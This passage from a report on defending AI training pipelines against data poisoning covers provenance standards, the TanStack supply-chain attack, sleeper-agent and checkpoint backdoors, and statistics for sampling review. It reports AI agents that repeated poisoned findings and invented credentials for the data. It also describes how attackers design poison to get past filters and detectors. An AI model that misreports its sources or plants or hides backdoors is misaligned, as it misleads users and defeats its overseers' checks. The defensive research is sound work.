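The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Outsiders can use the summary to see which kinds of sources a developer used, but it is too coarse to trace a single document.

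### Which tools record what

Croissant is a format from the industry consortium MLCommons for describing machine learning datasets. The current specification, version 1.1, dates from January 2026 and can record how a dataset, a file or a single record came about (MLCommons, 2026). It does this using PROV-O, a web standard that describes history in terms of entities (the data), activities (the processing steps) and agents (the people or software responsible).

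Croissant has the clearest evidence of wide use. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and names Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as an adopter of version 1.1. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the main sites for sharing datasets, embed the format in their pages. The ODI, a British non-profit that co-wrote version 1.1, has released a Croissant plugin for CKAN, a program for publishing open data.

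However, far fewer than 700,000 datasets may have a useful history. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, among other basics, but not a record of how the data was processed. A repository can generate the metadata from a dataset's existing documentation, so any gaps in the documentation carry over.

File hashes are optional too. MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with fixed versions, but advises against them for files that are still changing. The two SHA-256 fields in the specification's opening example hold 32 characters each, half the correct length, so a program that checked the files against them would reject both. Developers should therefore test the hashes in a Croissant file before relying on them.

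SPDX is a standard for bills of materials. It began with software, and version 3.0.1 also covers AI models and datasets. The metadata can identify creators, suppliers and distributors and include provenance and integrity information (SPDX, 2024). A "dataset profile" describes where data came from and how it was collected. The project published the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026, and SPDX (2026) lists fuller provenance information among the planned improvements. ISO has included the dataset profile in a draft international standard, which could encourage companies to adopt it but doesn't show how many have.

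CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, is a competing bill-of-materials standard that can also list models and datasets. If someone discovers poison in a dataset, either standard would help a developer find every product that used it. A bill of materials exposes a changed file only if it includes the file's hash and someone checks the file against that hash.

In-toto follows the process more closely by having whoever carries out a step sign a statement, called an attestation, with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The project's owner specifies in advance who may sign for each step, so checking the attestations reveals a skipped step or an unauthorised signer. SLSA, a security framework for software, uses in-toto attestations to record how a program was built and sets levels for how far people can trust those records. Version 1.2 also covers how changes to the source code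 were approved, including who reviewed them. According to SLSA (2026), the provenance built into npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, meets Level 2. Both were designed for software, but developers prepare training data by running a series of programs, so they could sign each extraction or filtering job in the same way.

Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a photo, video or other media file, in a format developed by an industry coalition called C2PA. They can record which device or program made the file and how it was edited later, and some cameras and image generators attach them automatically. A broken signature would reveal that a file was altered, but a missing credential is only weak evidence of tampering, because most files never had one and anyone can remove one. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials but notes that they don't establish whether the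 content is true.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces popular datasets back to their original sources, creators and licences. An audit like this could expose a false account of a dataset's origins, though the group's main concern is whether developers have permission to use the data.

| Tool | What it records | Tampering it could reveal | Tampering it would miss |
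|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Dataset contents, with optional history and hashes | Files that differ from the publisher's hashes | Poison present at publication |
| SPDX dataset profile, CycloneDX | Datasets and suppliers behind a product | Use of a dataset already known to be bad | Poison nobody has found yet |
| in-toto, SLSA | Who or what ran each step, with input and output hashes | Swapped files, skipped steps, unauthorised signers | Malicious input to an approved step |
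| C2PA content credentials | Origin and edits of a media file | Edits that break the signature | Honestly labelled but poisoned files |
| Data Provenance Initiative audits | Original sources, creators and licences | False or missing accounts of origin | Individual poisoned items |

In-toto attestations are the best fit for a developer's own pipeline because they link every step by hash. Croissant is more useful for data from elsewhere, since many publishers already supply Croissant metadata.

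### Malicious items with valid records

A provenance record shows who supplied an item, but not whether that person was honest. A contractor who writes 300 poisoned examples can sign them with a genuine key, and the record will correctly list the contractor as the source.

Honest suppliers can also end up signing malicious material, as a software attack showed in May 2026. According to SLSA, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a JavaScript project. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack's malicious packages had valid signatures and provenance that named the correct code repository and release process.

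The attackers had run their own code inside that process. They first submitted a proposed change, which a badly configured automatic check ran with the project's own privileges. Its code planted files in a shared cache, a store of files that different jobs reuse. When the real release job loaded those files, the attackers' code stole the job's temporary publishing credential. The provenance was accurate, since the release job had run in the right place, but the job was no longer doing what the project's owners intended.

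According to SLSA, the platform met only Level 2 of its framework, although some reports said the packages had met Level 3. SLSA says Level 3 would have blocked this route because it forbids one job from planting files in another's cache and requires signing keys to be kept out of reach. Data pipelines need the same separation. A job that processes pages from strangers should not be able to change files that other jobs rely on or reach the key that signs the finished dataset.

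The attack also left a clue outside the provenance, because both jobs that published the malicious packages ended with a "failed" status. An alert for failed jobs that still published something could have caught the attack within minutes. Another safeguard is to have an independent party repeat the work on separate machines and compare the results. For training data, that party would rerun the extraction and filters on the saved raw pages.

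The record also has to cover the model that training starts from. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can turn coding agents against their users. Possible results include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Many developers fine-tune a checkpoint that another organisation trained, and even a perfect record of their own fine-tuning data would not reveal poison already in that checkpoint.

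An attacker may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could plant a backdoor in a capable agent. Advanced AI agents found such edits. A dataset record would not reveal them, but a signed hash of the checkpoint would expose any edit made after signing.

### AI agents as provenance auditors

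Many datasets come without a signed history, so an auditor has to judge them from other evidence. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested how well AI agents could do this. They studied data tables that agents find online and use for research, rather than training data, but the agents faced a similar decision about whether to trust a stranger's dataset.

The researchers took genuine datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two poisoned versions of each, one to overturn the finding the original supported and one to exaggerate it. Some versions had altered values and others had invented rows, and all came with misleading documentation. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the poisoned versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

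They then asked three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to research each topic. In the first 450 runs, the agents flagged a problem with the poisoned data only 6% of the time. In almost half the runs, they repeated the false findings without any caveat. Some gave the fake data credentials it didn't have. One agent, for example, said that the poisoned dataset came from a preregistered study.

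A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions, with 150 runs each. In the first, the agents received only a short research request. In the second, they also had instructions to act as a careful and critical scientist. The third added a provenance audit with five checks:

- whether credible papers cited the dataset
- whether downloads, stars and similar signs suggested that people trusted it
- whether simple statistics looked odd
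- whether it agreed with related datasets
- whether someone might have manipulated it deliberately

| Condition | Agent flagged the poisoned data | Agent used it in the analysis | Poison affected the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 8% | 86% | 77.3% |
| Critical scientist | 30.7% | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| Provenance audit | 77.3% | 40% | 8.7% |

The last column includes runs in which the agent reported poisoned results with caveats. With the audit, no run produced poisoned findings without a caveat or warning. The agents also became better at explaining what was wrong. They identified deliberate manipulation in 58.7% of the audited runs, compared with 14% of runs with the critical-scientist instructions alone. In another 18.7% of the audited runs, they noticed the problem but blamed an honest mistake.

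The audit wrongly advised against using three genuine datasets, a false positive rate of 2% by the researchers' count. All three contained real statistical oddities.

The agents often caught different cases. With the audit, detection rose from 77.3% to 96% when a dataset counted as suspicious if any of the three agents flagged it. An auditor who uses three different models would therefore catch more tampering than an auditor who uses only the best one, but would probably also get more false alarms.

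Gyevnár and colleagues also measured which checks were most closely linked to a high-risk verdict. Disagreement with related datasets had the strongest link, with an odds ratio of about 648, meaning that a worse score on this check multiplied the odds of a high-risk verdict by roughly that much. Statistical anomalies followed at 145, then missing citations at 33 and weak signs of popularity at 30. These figures reflect how the agents weighed their own evidence and don't directly measure how well each check separates poisoned data from clean data. The low rank of popularity is sensible because attackers can inflate download counts and create fake accounts.

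The two strongest checks suited this kind of poison because the attackers had changed the overall pattern in a table. A training dataset with 250 poisoned documents among 100 million could still have genuine citations and ordinary statistics, and closely resemble similar datasets. An agent's audit could help a developer decide whether to accept an unfamiliar dataset, but finding a few bad documents in a reputable one would still require reading the documents.

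## Allow for poison that reviewers and filters miss

Reviewers and automated filters miss some of the poisoned documents they check, so the sample sizes calculated earlier, which are based on perfect detection, are too small. The inspector can make up for the misses by reading more documents if they are independent of each other, but not if the check misses one kind of poison every time.

### Reading more to make up for misses

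As before, each poisoned item has a chance of f × s of reaching a reviewer who recognises it. With d of them, the detection probability is

P = 1 − (1 − f·s)^d

Solving for the sample size gives

n = (N/s) × (1 − β^(1/d))

This is the earlier sample size divided by s. Reviewers who recognise half of the poisoned items must read twice as many documents as perfect reviewers. The table gives the share of the dataset they must read for a 95% chance of detection.

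| Recognition rate (s) | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.9% | 2.95% | 1.19% |
| 70% | 37.0% | 4.22% | 1.70% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 5.90% | 2.38% |
| 20% | Out of reach | 14.8% | 5.96% |
| 5% | Out of reach | 59.0% | 23.8% |

Two cells cannot be reached because even reading everything gives a detection probability of only 1 − (1 − s)^d. With ten poisoned items (d = 10), that is 89% at a recognition rate of s = 20% and 40% at s = 5%.

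For larger doses, the formula makes even a poor check look excellent because it treats every miss as independent of the others. Suppose a program reads all 100 million documents in a dataset but recognises only 5% of poisoned ones. The formula gives it a probability above 99.999% of recognising at least one of 250 poisoned documents, which is not credible.

### When the check misses every copy

Attackers often make all their poisoned items to the same design, so a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the first one will probably miss the others too.

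Suppose there is a 50% chance that the poison's design is invisible to the check, and that otherwise the check recognises every poisoned item. Reading 2.38% of the data then gives a 49.9% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned items, and reading the entire dataset raises that only to 50%. Looking up the average recognition rate of 50% in the table would wrongly give a 95% chance from reading the same 2.38%.

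If v is the chance that the check can recognise the design at all, and s is the recognition rate when it can, then

P = v × (1 − (1 − f·s)^d)

and P can never exceed v. Designs can also differ in a less extreme way, with one easy to spot and another difficult. Putting the average recognition rate into the simple formula then still overstates the chance of detection.

The limit also makes a clean result weaker evidence against tampering. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the probability of tampering from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 21. If there is an even chance that the design is invisible, a clean result lowers it only to about 1 in 3.

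The attacker can partly control v. Anyone who can run the developer's filter can test several poison designs and use one that passes. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors in AI systems, warns that insiders are well placed to do this because they can examine the filters and write poison to evade them. It recommends keeping the filters secret and splitting the work on them between teams, but acknowledges that this may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

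A second check raises v only if it catches some poison that the first misses. In the audits by Gyevnár and colleagues, the three AI agents missed an average of about 23% of the poisoned datasets. All three missed the same dataset 4% of the time, compared with the roughly 1% expected if their misses had been independent.

### Estimating the recognition rate with planted items

A developer can measure s by adding known poisoned items to the reviewers' work and counting how many they report. *AI Integrity* recommends a version of this for filters, called canary testing, in which the developer plants malicious samples that a filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have sabotaged the filter.

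The items planted to test reviewers can be harmless, such as text that switches to German after a meaningless phrase. The developer should add them to the review queue and not to the frozen dataset, so that none can end up in training. They should also be rare, because reviewers who find one on every page will be more alert than they would be in a real inspection.

If reviewers recognise 70 of 100 planted items, the best estimate of s is 70%, but the true value could easily be lower. The 95% lower limit is about 62%, and planning with that figure makes the sample 13% larger. Smaller tests are less precise. Even if reviewers recognise all m planted items, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/m), which is only 74% for ten items and 90% for thirty.

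These limits treat the planted items as independent, which they aren't if many share a design. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a standard correction for samples that come in groups, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the sample size by D gives roughly the number of independent items that would provide the same information. In one of Stevenson's examples, surveyors ask all 75 households in each village about cooking stoves. With ρ at 0.2, D is 15.8, so 75 neighbours provide about as much information as five households picked independently.

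Suppose an inspector plants 100 items, 20 from each of five designs. If the design accounts for half the variation in recognition, D is 10.5 and the 100 items give about as much information as ten independent ones. If the design accounts for all of it, they give only as much as five. An inspector should therefore plant a few items from each of many designs.

Even then, the estimate covers only the designs that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches sudden switches to German may still miss a subtle flaw in a coding example. For designs that nobody has planted, s is unknown and may be zero.

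Recognition rates can also fall when a check moves from a trial to real work. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a viral disease of cattle that caught 83% of infected animals in experiments but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. In later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia it caught 75% to 80%, and the report uses 80% for planning. If a data inspector planned for a 95% chance of detection assuming s was 80%, but the true rate was 59%, the actual chance would be 89%.

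### What animal health surveys do about imperfect tests

Veterinary researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A country that exports livestock may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, using tests that miss some infected animals and wrongly flag some healthy ones.

Most surveys used to assume a perfect test or an infinitely large population. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, worked out the exact probabilities without either assumption. With s as the chance that the test flags an infected animal and r as the chance that it flags a healthy one, the chance that it flags nothing in a sample of n is

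sum, for y from 0 to d, of [C(d, y) × C(N − d, n − y) / C(N, n)] × (1 − s)^y × (1 − r)^(n − y)

The part in square brackets is the chance that the sample contains exactly y infected animals. The rest is the chance that the test misses all y of them and clears all the healthy ones. Because the exact formula is awkward to compute, Cameron and Baldock gave an approximation and a program called FreeCalc. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) lists a simpler formula for tests that never flag a healthy animal, 1 − (1 − f·s)^d, which is the same as the one above for poisoned data.

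The inspectors first choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection the survey should be able to detect. As *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* explains, they then test the hypothesis that the true level is at least that high, and reject it if their results would be very unlikely under it. This gives the same kind of guarantee as the one for poisoned data, with d/N as the design prevalence.

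A survey can still pass with a few positive tests. Stevenson explains that the method gives a cut-point, the largest number of positives still consistent with an infection level below the design prevalence. AusVet's *1-Stage Freedom analysis*, an online version of FreeCalc, calculates both the sample size and the cut-point.

*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* includes a plan of this kind for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. For a population of 5,000 pigs and a design prevalence of 10%, the plan called for 29 samples with a cut-point of zero. The test was expected to catch 98% of infections and wrongly flag 0.1% of healthy animals. If 10% of the pigs had been infected, there was about a 5% chance that all 29 tests would come back negative.

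The cut-point works there because infections at the design prevalence would far outnumber the false alarms. Poison can be much rarer. Suppose a filter scans 100 million documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 100,000 clean documents, and that total will typically vary by about 300 either way by chance. Flagging another 200 poisoned documents would not make the total look unusual, so someone has to examine the flagged documents rather than rely on the count.

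Vets also allow for infections that their testing misses. The US agriculture department's animal health service, USDA APHIS, says that a testing protocol may include sending positive samples to other laboratories or returning to the farm for more samples. These steps nearly eliminate false alarms, but each is another chance to dismiss a real infection, so the agency says that the sample size must allow for the sensitivity of the whole protocol. Sergeant's rule for tests in series is to multiply their sensitivities. If a filter flags 80% of poisoned documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the two steps together catch 56% of the poisoned documents.

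### Letting a cheap filter read everything first

Two-stage screening applies the same idea to data. A cheap filter reads every document, and people read a random sample of those it flags.

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter flags 80% of the poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. The filter would flag 200 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so about 1 in 500 flagged documents would be poisoned, compared with 1 in 400,000 in the whole dataset.

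Reviewers with a recognition rate of 70% then read 2,450 documents from the pile. Each poisoned document in it has a 2.445% chance of reaching a reviewer and then a 70% chance of recognition, or 1.71% overall. With 200 of them in the pile,

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0171)^200 = 97%

If the same reviewers read 2,450 documents chosen at random from the whole dataset, the detection probability would be 0.4%. To reach 97% that way, they would have to read about 1.96 million documents, which would cost $4.4 million. At the earlier prices, the 2,450 reviews cost about $5,500. Filtering the whole dataset with the cheapest language model costs $12,500, if that model can perform as well as the filter in this example.

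A short formula gives the number of reviews for a 95% chance of detection. If the filter flags a share t of the poison and a share r of the clean documents, reviewers need to read roughly

3rN / (t·s·d)

flagged documents, which is about 2,140 here. The number of reviews rises in proportion to r. The inspector can measure r almost directly from the share of documents flagged, since nearly all of them are clean. Measuring t takes planted items, and the same warning applies: the result holds only for the designs planted.

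If the filter doesn't respond to the attacker's design, it will flag poisoned documents at the same rate as clean ones. It will flag an average of 0.25 of the 250 poisoned documents, so the flagged set will usually contain no poison. The 2,450 reviews then have a 0.4% chance of detecting the poison, the same as if reviewers had picked documents at random. Reading all 100,000 flagged documents, for $225,000, would raise this only to 16%.

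| Filter | Poison flagged | Clean documents flagged | Detection with 2,450 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random reading | — | — | 0.4% |
| As in the example | 80% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Weaker on poison | 20% | 0.1% | 58% |
| More false alarms | 80% | 1% | 29% |
| Blind to the design | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rates poison as cleaner than average | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

An inspector who thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter can't detect the poison's design should put the overall detection probability at about 49%, the average of 97% if the filter can detect it and 0.4% if it can't. A full plan should therefore also include reading some examples that the filter didn't flag.

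*AI Integrity* argues that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant 250,000, which the paper estimates is still only about 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model. This is a good argument against relying on a filter to clean the data, but an inspector who needs to find only one example could easily detect an attack that size, because the filter would flag nearly all of the 250,000 documents. If the attacker designs poison that the filter can't recognise, they need to plant only 250.

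### What detectors achieve

Few published detectors match the filter in the example, and the score researchers usually report, AUROC, often hides this. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that ranks each poisoned document above 99% of the clean ones has an AUROC of 0.99, but in a dataset of 100 million documents, it would still rank about a million clean documents above each poisoned one.

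Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show how misleading the score can be. They studied an attack that changes only the images' labels, leaving the images themselves intact. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos, was enough to plant a backdoor. In one version, the trigger made the model mistake dogs for cats. They compared ways of finding the changed labels, including Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and a "prototype" audit, which checks whether an image resembles the average of another category more than the average of its own.

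Confident Learning scored slightly higher than the other detector on AUROC (0.959 against 0.951) but much lower on AUPRC (0.353 against 0.727), which depends much more on how much of the top of the ranking is poison. Within the limit on how many images a defender could remove, it found about half as many of the changed labels, and a model retrained on the remaining images kept much more of the backdoor. Inspectors should therefore check how much poison a detector finds among the items that reviewers will read.

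The same experiments show that a check should not learn from the data it is checking. One audit compares an image's label with the labels of the most similar images. When Dey and Islam measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, the audit scored 0.546, barely better than guessing. When they used DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels, it scored 0.967. The poisoned model had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so they no longer stood out.

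With DINOv2, the prototype audit caught 90% of the changed labels in a truck-to-deer attack while flagging only 69 of 48,500 clean images, or 0.14%. That is close to the performance of the filter in the worked example. In the dog-to-cat attack, where the categories look alike, catching 90% meant flagging 4.3% of the clean images. Finding the cut-off for 90% required the true labels. With a cut-off that a real defender could choose, the audit caught 91.3% of the changed labels in the first attack and 67.7% in the second.

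An attacker who knew about the prototype audit could evade it. When Dey and Islam chose dog-to-cat label changes to do this, the audit retrieved only 1.4% of them. The neighbour audit, which had scored worse in every earlier comparison, retrieved 58.5% of the same changes. These results come from one dataset of familiar objects, and DINOv2 may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images.

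Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, offer something closer to a guarantee. They briefly train a model on the suspect images, then add random noise to each image and measure how much the model's predictions change. Predictions tend to change less for poisoned images than for clean ones, because an effective trigger still works through some noise. The researchers flag any image whose predictions are unusually stable.

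They prove that the method will catch a poisoned image if the size of the trigger, measured by how much it changes the pixels, is at least

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The model gives the attacker's category a probability p when it sees the triggered image, ζ limits how far noise can shift the model's predictions for that image, and q limits the chance that the image without the trigger lands in the attacker's category under noise. For example, if σ is 1, p is 0.99, ζ is 0.5 and q is 0.2, R is about 0.82. The proof also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's category. Since the inspector doesn't know the trigger, the guarantee is conditional: the method catches the attack if the trigger is strong enough.

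A second theorem limits the false positive rate to about 6% with the settings used in the main tests, but the measured rate ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. The theorem assumes that the clean images used to set the threshold are like those in the dataset, which may not have been true. Across four datasets, the method caught 84.5% to 100% of images with triggers above the chosen size.

Lin and colleagues also tried ten kinds of attack on versions of CIFAR-10 with categories of unequal size. When the largest category was twice the size of the smallest, the method caught 87% to 97% of the poisoned images. When it was 100 times the size, the method caught 52% to 100%. At that ratio, three of the twelve rival methods caught nothing in the simplest attack. Attackers who adapted to the method by using weaker triggers or mixing in correctly labelled images cut its detection rate to between 46% and 60%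 in the most unequal datasets. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models.

The most common automated checks for text are the quality filters that developers already run on web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared how often these filters keep published sets of poisoned text and clean versions of the same text. The rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, so the filters barely separated poisoned text from clean text. One widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of the text from a source of poisoned text called Poison Fountain as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

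Perplexity filters can also flag clean examples more often than poisoned ones. They flag text that is hard for a language model to predict, on the theory that poison looks strange. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter, which caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of another while wrongly flagging up to 5% of clean ones. The poison was easier to predict than the clean text. The paper notes that flagging the most predictable examples might have worked better, but an inspector can't know in advance whether the next attack's poison will be easier or harder to predict than clean text.

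*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples that read like ordinary ones. Most set-ups found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means flagging all the poison and nothing else, and it missed most of the poisoned examples.

Language models detect tampering better when they can investigate rather than only read the data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to score the risk of whole fine-tuning jobs. Eight jobs were attacks built from examples that each looked harmless, and five were legitimate. The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools.

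| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus summaries covering every example | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All tools, including code and harmfulness tests adapted to the attack | 56.2% | 60.1% |

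The summaries probably helped because the agent otherwise opened examples one at a time and saw only some of them. The full set of tools helped because the agent could work out a possible trigger or code from the data and try it on the model. These figures are rough because each set of tools had only 100 audits of genuine jobs, so a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools caught just 6.2% of the attacks. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

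A better reviewer or filter can't solve the whole problem. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poison survives item-by-item filtering even when the filter has a full description of the attack. Clarke and colleagues likewise conclude from their dilution experiments that judging examples one at a time can underestimate what a dataset will teach a model.

### Why no detector works against every attacker

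Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attack, except on very simple kinds of data.

In their setting, a detector receives N items and has to decide whether someone tampered with them. There is an even chance that all the items are clean. Otherwise, an attacker has replaced some share of them with items of their own. The detector has a big advantage, since it knows exactly how likely every possible clean item is. But it knows nothing about the attacker, except that the poisoned items follow a very different pattern from the clean ones. The two patterns can overlap by at most a small amount, β. (This is a different β from the acceptable chance of a miss.)

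If there are infinitely many possible items, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than tossing a coin. If there are K possible items, a detector with an error rate of at most α needs a dataset of at least roughly

N = √(β × K × ln(1/(2α)))

items. A simple case shows why. Imagine a billion possible items, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a million of them and uses only those, so β is 0.001. Each poisoned item is also a perfectly normal clean item, so looking at them one by one reveals nothing. The only clue is that items from the smaller set start to repeat sooner. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives about 1,270 items, roughly the point at which repeats become likely.

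Real data has far more than a billion possible items. With the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector for CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 images. Even for black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, the minimum is 10^116. They consider universal detection feasible only for the smallest tables, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements. For text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^7500 possible documents of 1,500 tokens, so the formula gives a minimum of about 10^3748 documents.

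The theorem covers detectors that examine the training data as well as those that examine only the finished model, because a detector with the data could always train the model itself. More clean examples don't help, since the theorem assumes the detector is already given complete information about clean data.

However, the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that every detector has an attack that defeats it, but not that a real attacker could find that attack. It also doesn't require the poisoned data to plant a working backdoor. Real attackers have to teach the model something, which restricts what they can write and may leave traces. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example in which an attacker evades the detector and still affects the model. The detector looks for anything unusual in the data along one direction. The attacker knows the direction and moves half of 150 data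 points in a way that shifts the classifier's decisions but leaves the detector's measurements unchanged.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker. If the developer knows what the attacker's items look like, detection becomes a choice between two known hypotheses and can succeed. A developer who tests a filter on planted items is making this kind of assumption, and should state which poison designs the filter catches. Pichler and colleagues add that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models and omit the false alarm rate on clean ones.

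The proof also assumes that the detector can use only the content of the data. A hash that doesn't match, or a record showing that 300 examples came from an account opened the day before, is evidence that an attacker can't remove by writing more convincing text.

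## Divide the budget among data sources

Most developers have one review budget for several kinds of data. Suppose the budget covers 5,000 reviews, and the developer has 100 million web documents, 100,000 fine-tuning examples and 50,000 preference pairs. If the inspector samples everything at the same rate, 4,993 reviews go to web documents, 5 to fine-tuning examples and 2 to preference pairs. If an attacker poisons 250 items and reviewers recognise 70% of the poisoned items they see, the chance of catching at least one is below 1%, whichever kind of data the attacker chooses. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have found better ways to divide a small budget.

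### How financial auditors allocate effort

Auditors can rarely examine every transaction in a company's accounts, so they sample. The PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, sets out its sampling standard in *AS 2315*. Many other countries use ISA 530 or a national edition of it, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022).

Both standards use a "tolerable misstatement", roughly the largest error an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. It corresponds to d for poisoned data. The PCAOB adds that auditors who sample only part of an account should normally set a lower figure, because the rest may contain errors too. Data inspectors have a similar reason to lower d for each source, since an attacker can spread poison over several.

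Auditors also assess how likely a misstatement is to get past everyone else. PCAOB offers a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk of missing a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. IR is the inherent risk that one occurs, and CR is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it. AP is the chance that the auditor's other checks, such as comparing the figures with expectations, miss it. TD, which this report calls β, is the remaining risk allowed for the sample.

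In one of the PCAOB's examples, AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, so TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. The sample needs only a 67% chance of catching the misstatement, because the other checks could also catch it. For 250 poisoned items among 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the same calculation would cut the sample from 1,702 reviews to 627.

Data inspectors should be wary of this discount. Multiplying the risks assumes that the checks fail independently, but text written to get past a filter may also fool the reviewers. The model also assumes that auditors almost always recognise a misstatement when they examine one.

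The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one big enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. Tiny training sets that directly shape the model's behaviour should also be read in full. Reading all 69 "hardcoded" examples in the Olmo fine-tuning recipe would cost about $155.

Auditors can divide the remaining items into strata, often by value. In IAASA's example, 20% of the items in an account hold 90% of the value. An auditor may concentrate on those items, but the results support a conclusion only about that 90%. The auditor needs a separate sample or other evidence for the rest, unless it is too small to matter. For training data, provenance records provide the strata.

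The auditor also has to sample from the right list. PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted purchases by sampling the recorded ones, and so has to sample from a source that would include them. Likewise, an inspector who suspects that someone deleted examples of the model refusing harmful requests should sample the suppliers' delivery records and check that each sampled item is still in the dataset.

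Monetary-unit sampling directs effort towards valuable items without separate strata. The auditor draws individual dollars at random and examines the invoice that each dollar belongs to. If three invoices are for $900, $90 and $10, a random dollar has a 90% chance of belonging to the first, 9% to the second and 1% to the third.

### Weighting training data

The closest equivalent of a dollar in training data is an exposure, which is one instance of the model training on an item. An inspector can pick random positions in the planned training order and read the items there. A document with four exposures is then four times as likely to be selected as a document with one.

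There is good evidence that repetition matters, at least for memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. How well the models memorised a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus. These results are only indirect evidence about poison, because backdoors seem to respond differently to corpus size. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely weakened them.

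The evidence for giving more weight to later data is mixed. Wei and colleagues also trained six models with text inserted at different phases, and found that a model can forget text it stops seeing. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps and saw their German-switching backdoor fade slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in pretraining.

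By contrast, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that when a special batch of text was added at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the training data, the timing did not affect the share of it that the model retained in the long run. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one study in which models tended to forget early examples and another in which they memorised least in the middle of training. The agent backdoors described earlier survived every later stage. Within fine-tuning, one attack needed more poison when all of it came last.

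A reasonable weight for an item is its number of exposures divided by the d for its stage. This weight relies on doses that researchers measured at each stage, whereas one that rose steadily through training would be mostly guesswork. With the values of d suggested earlier, 100 for pretraining and 10 for fine-tuning, a fine-tuning example counts as much as ten web documents if the model sees each item once.

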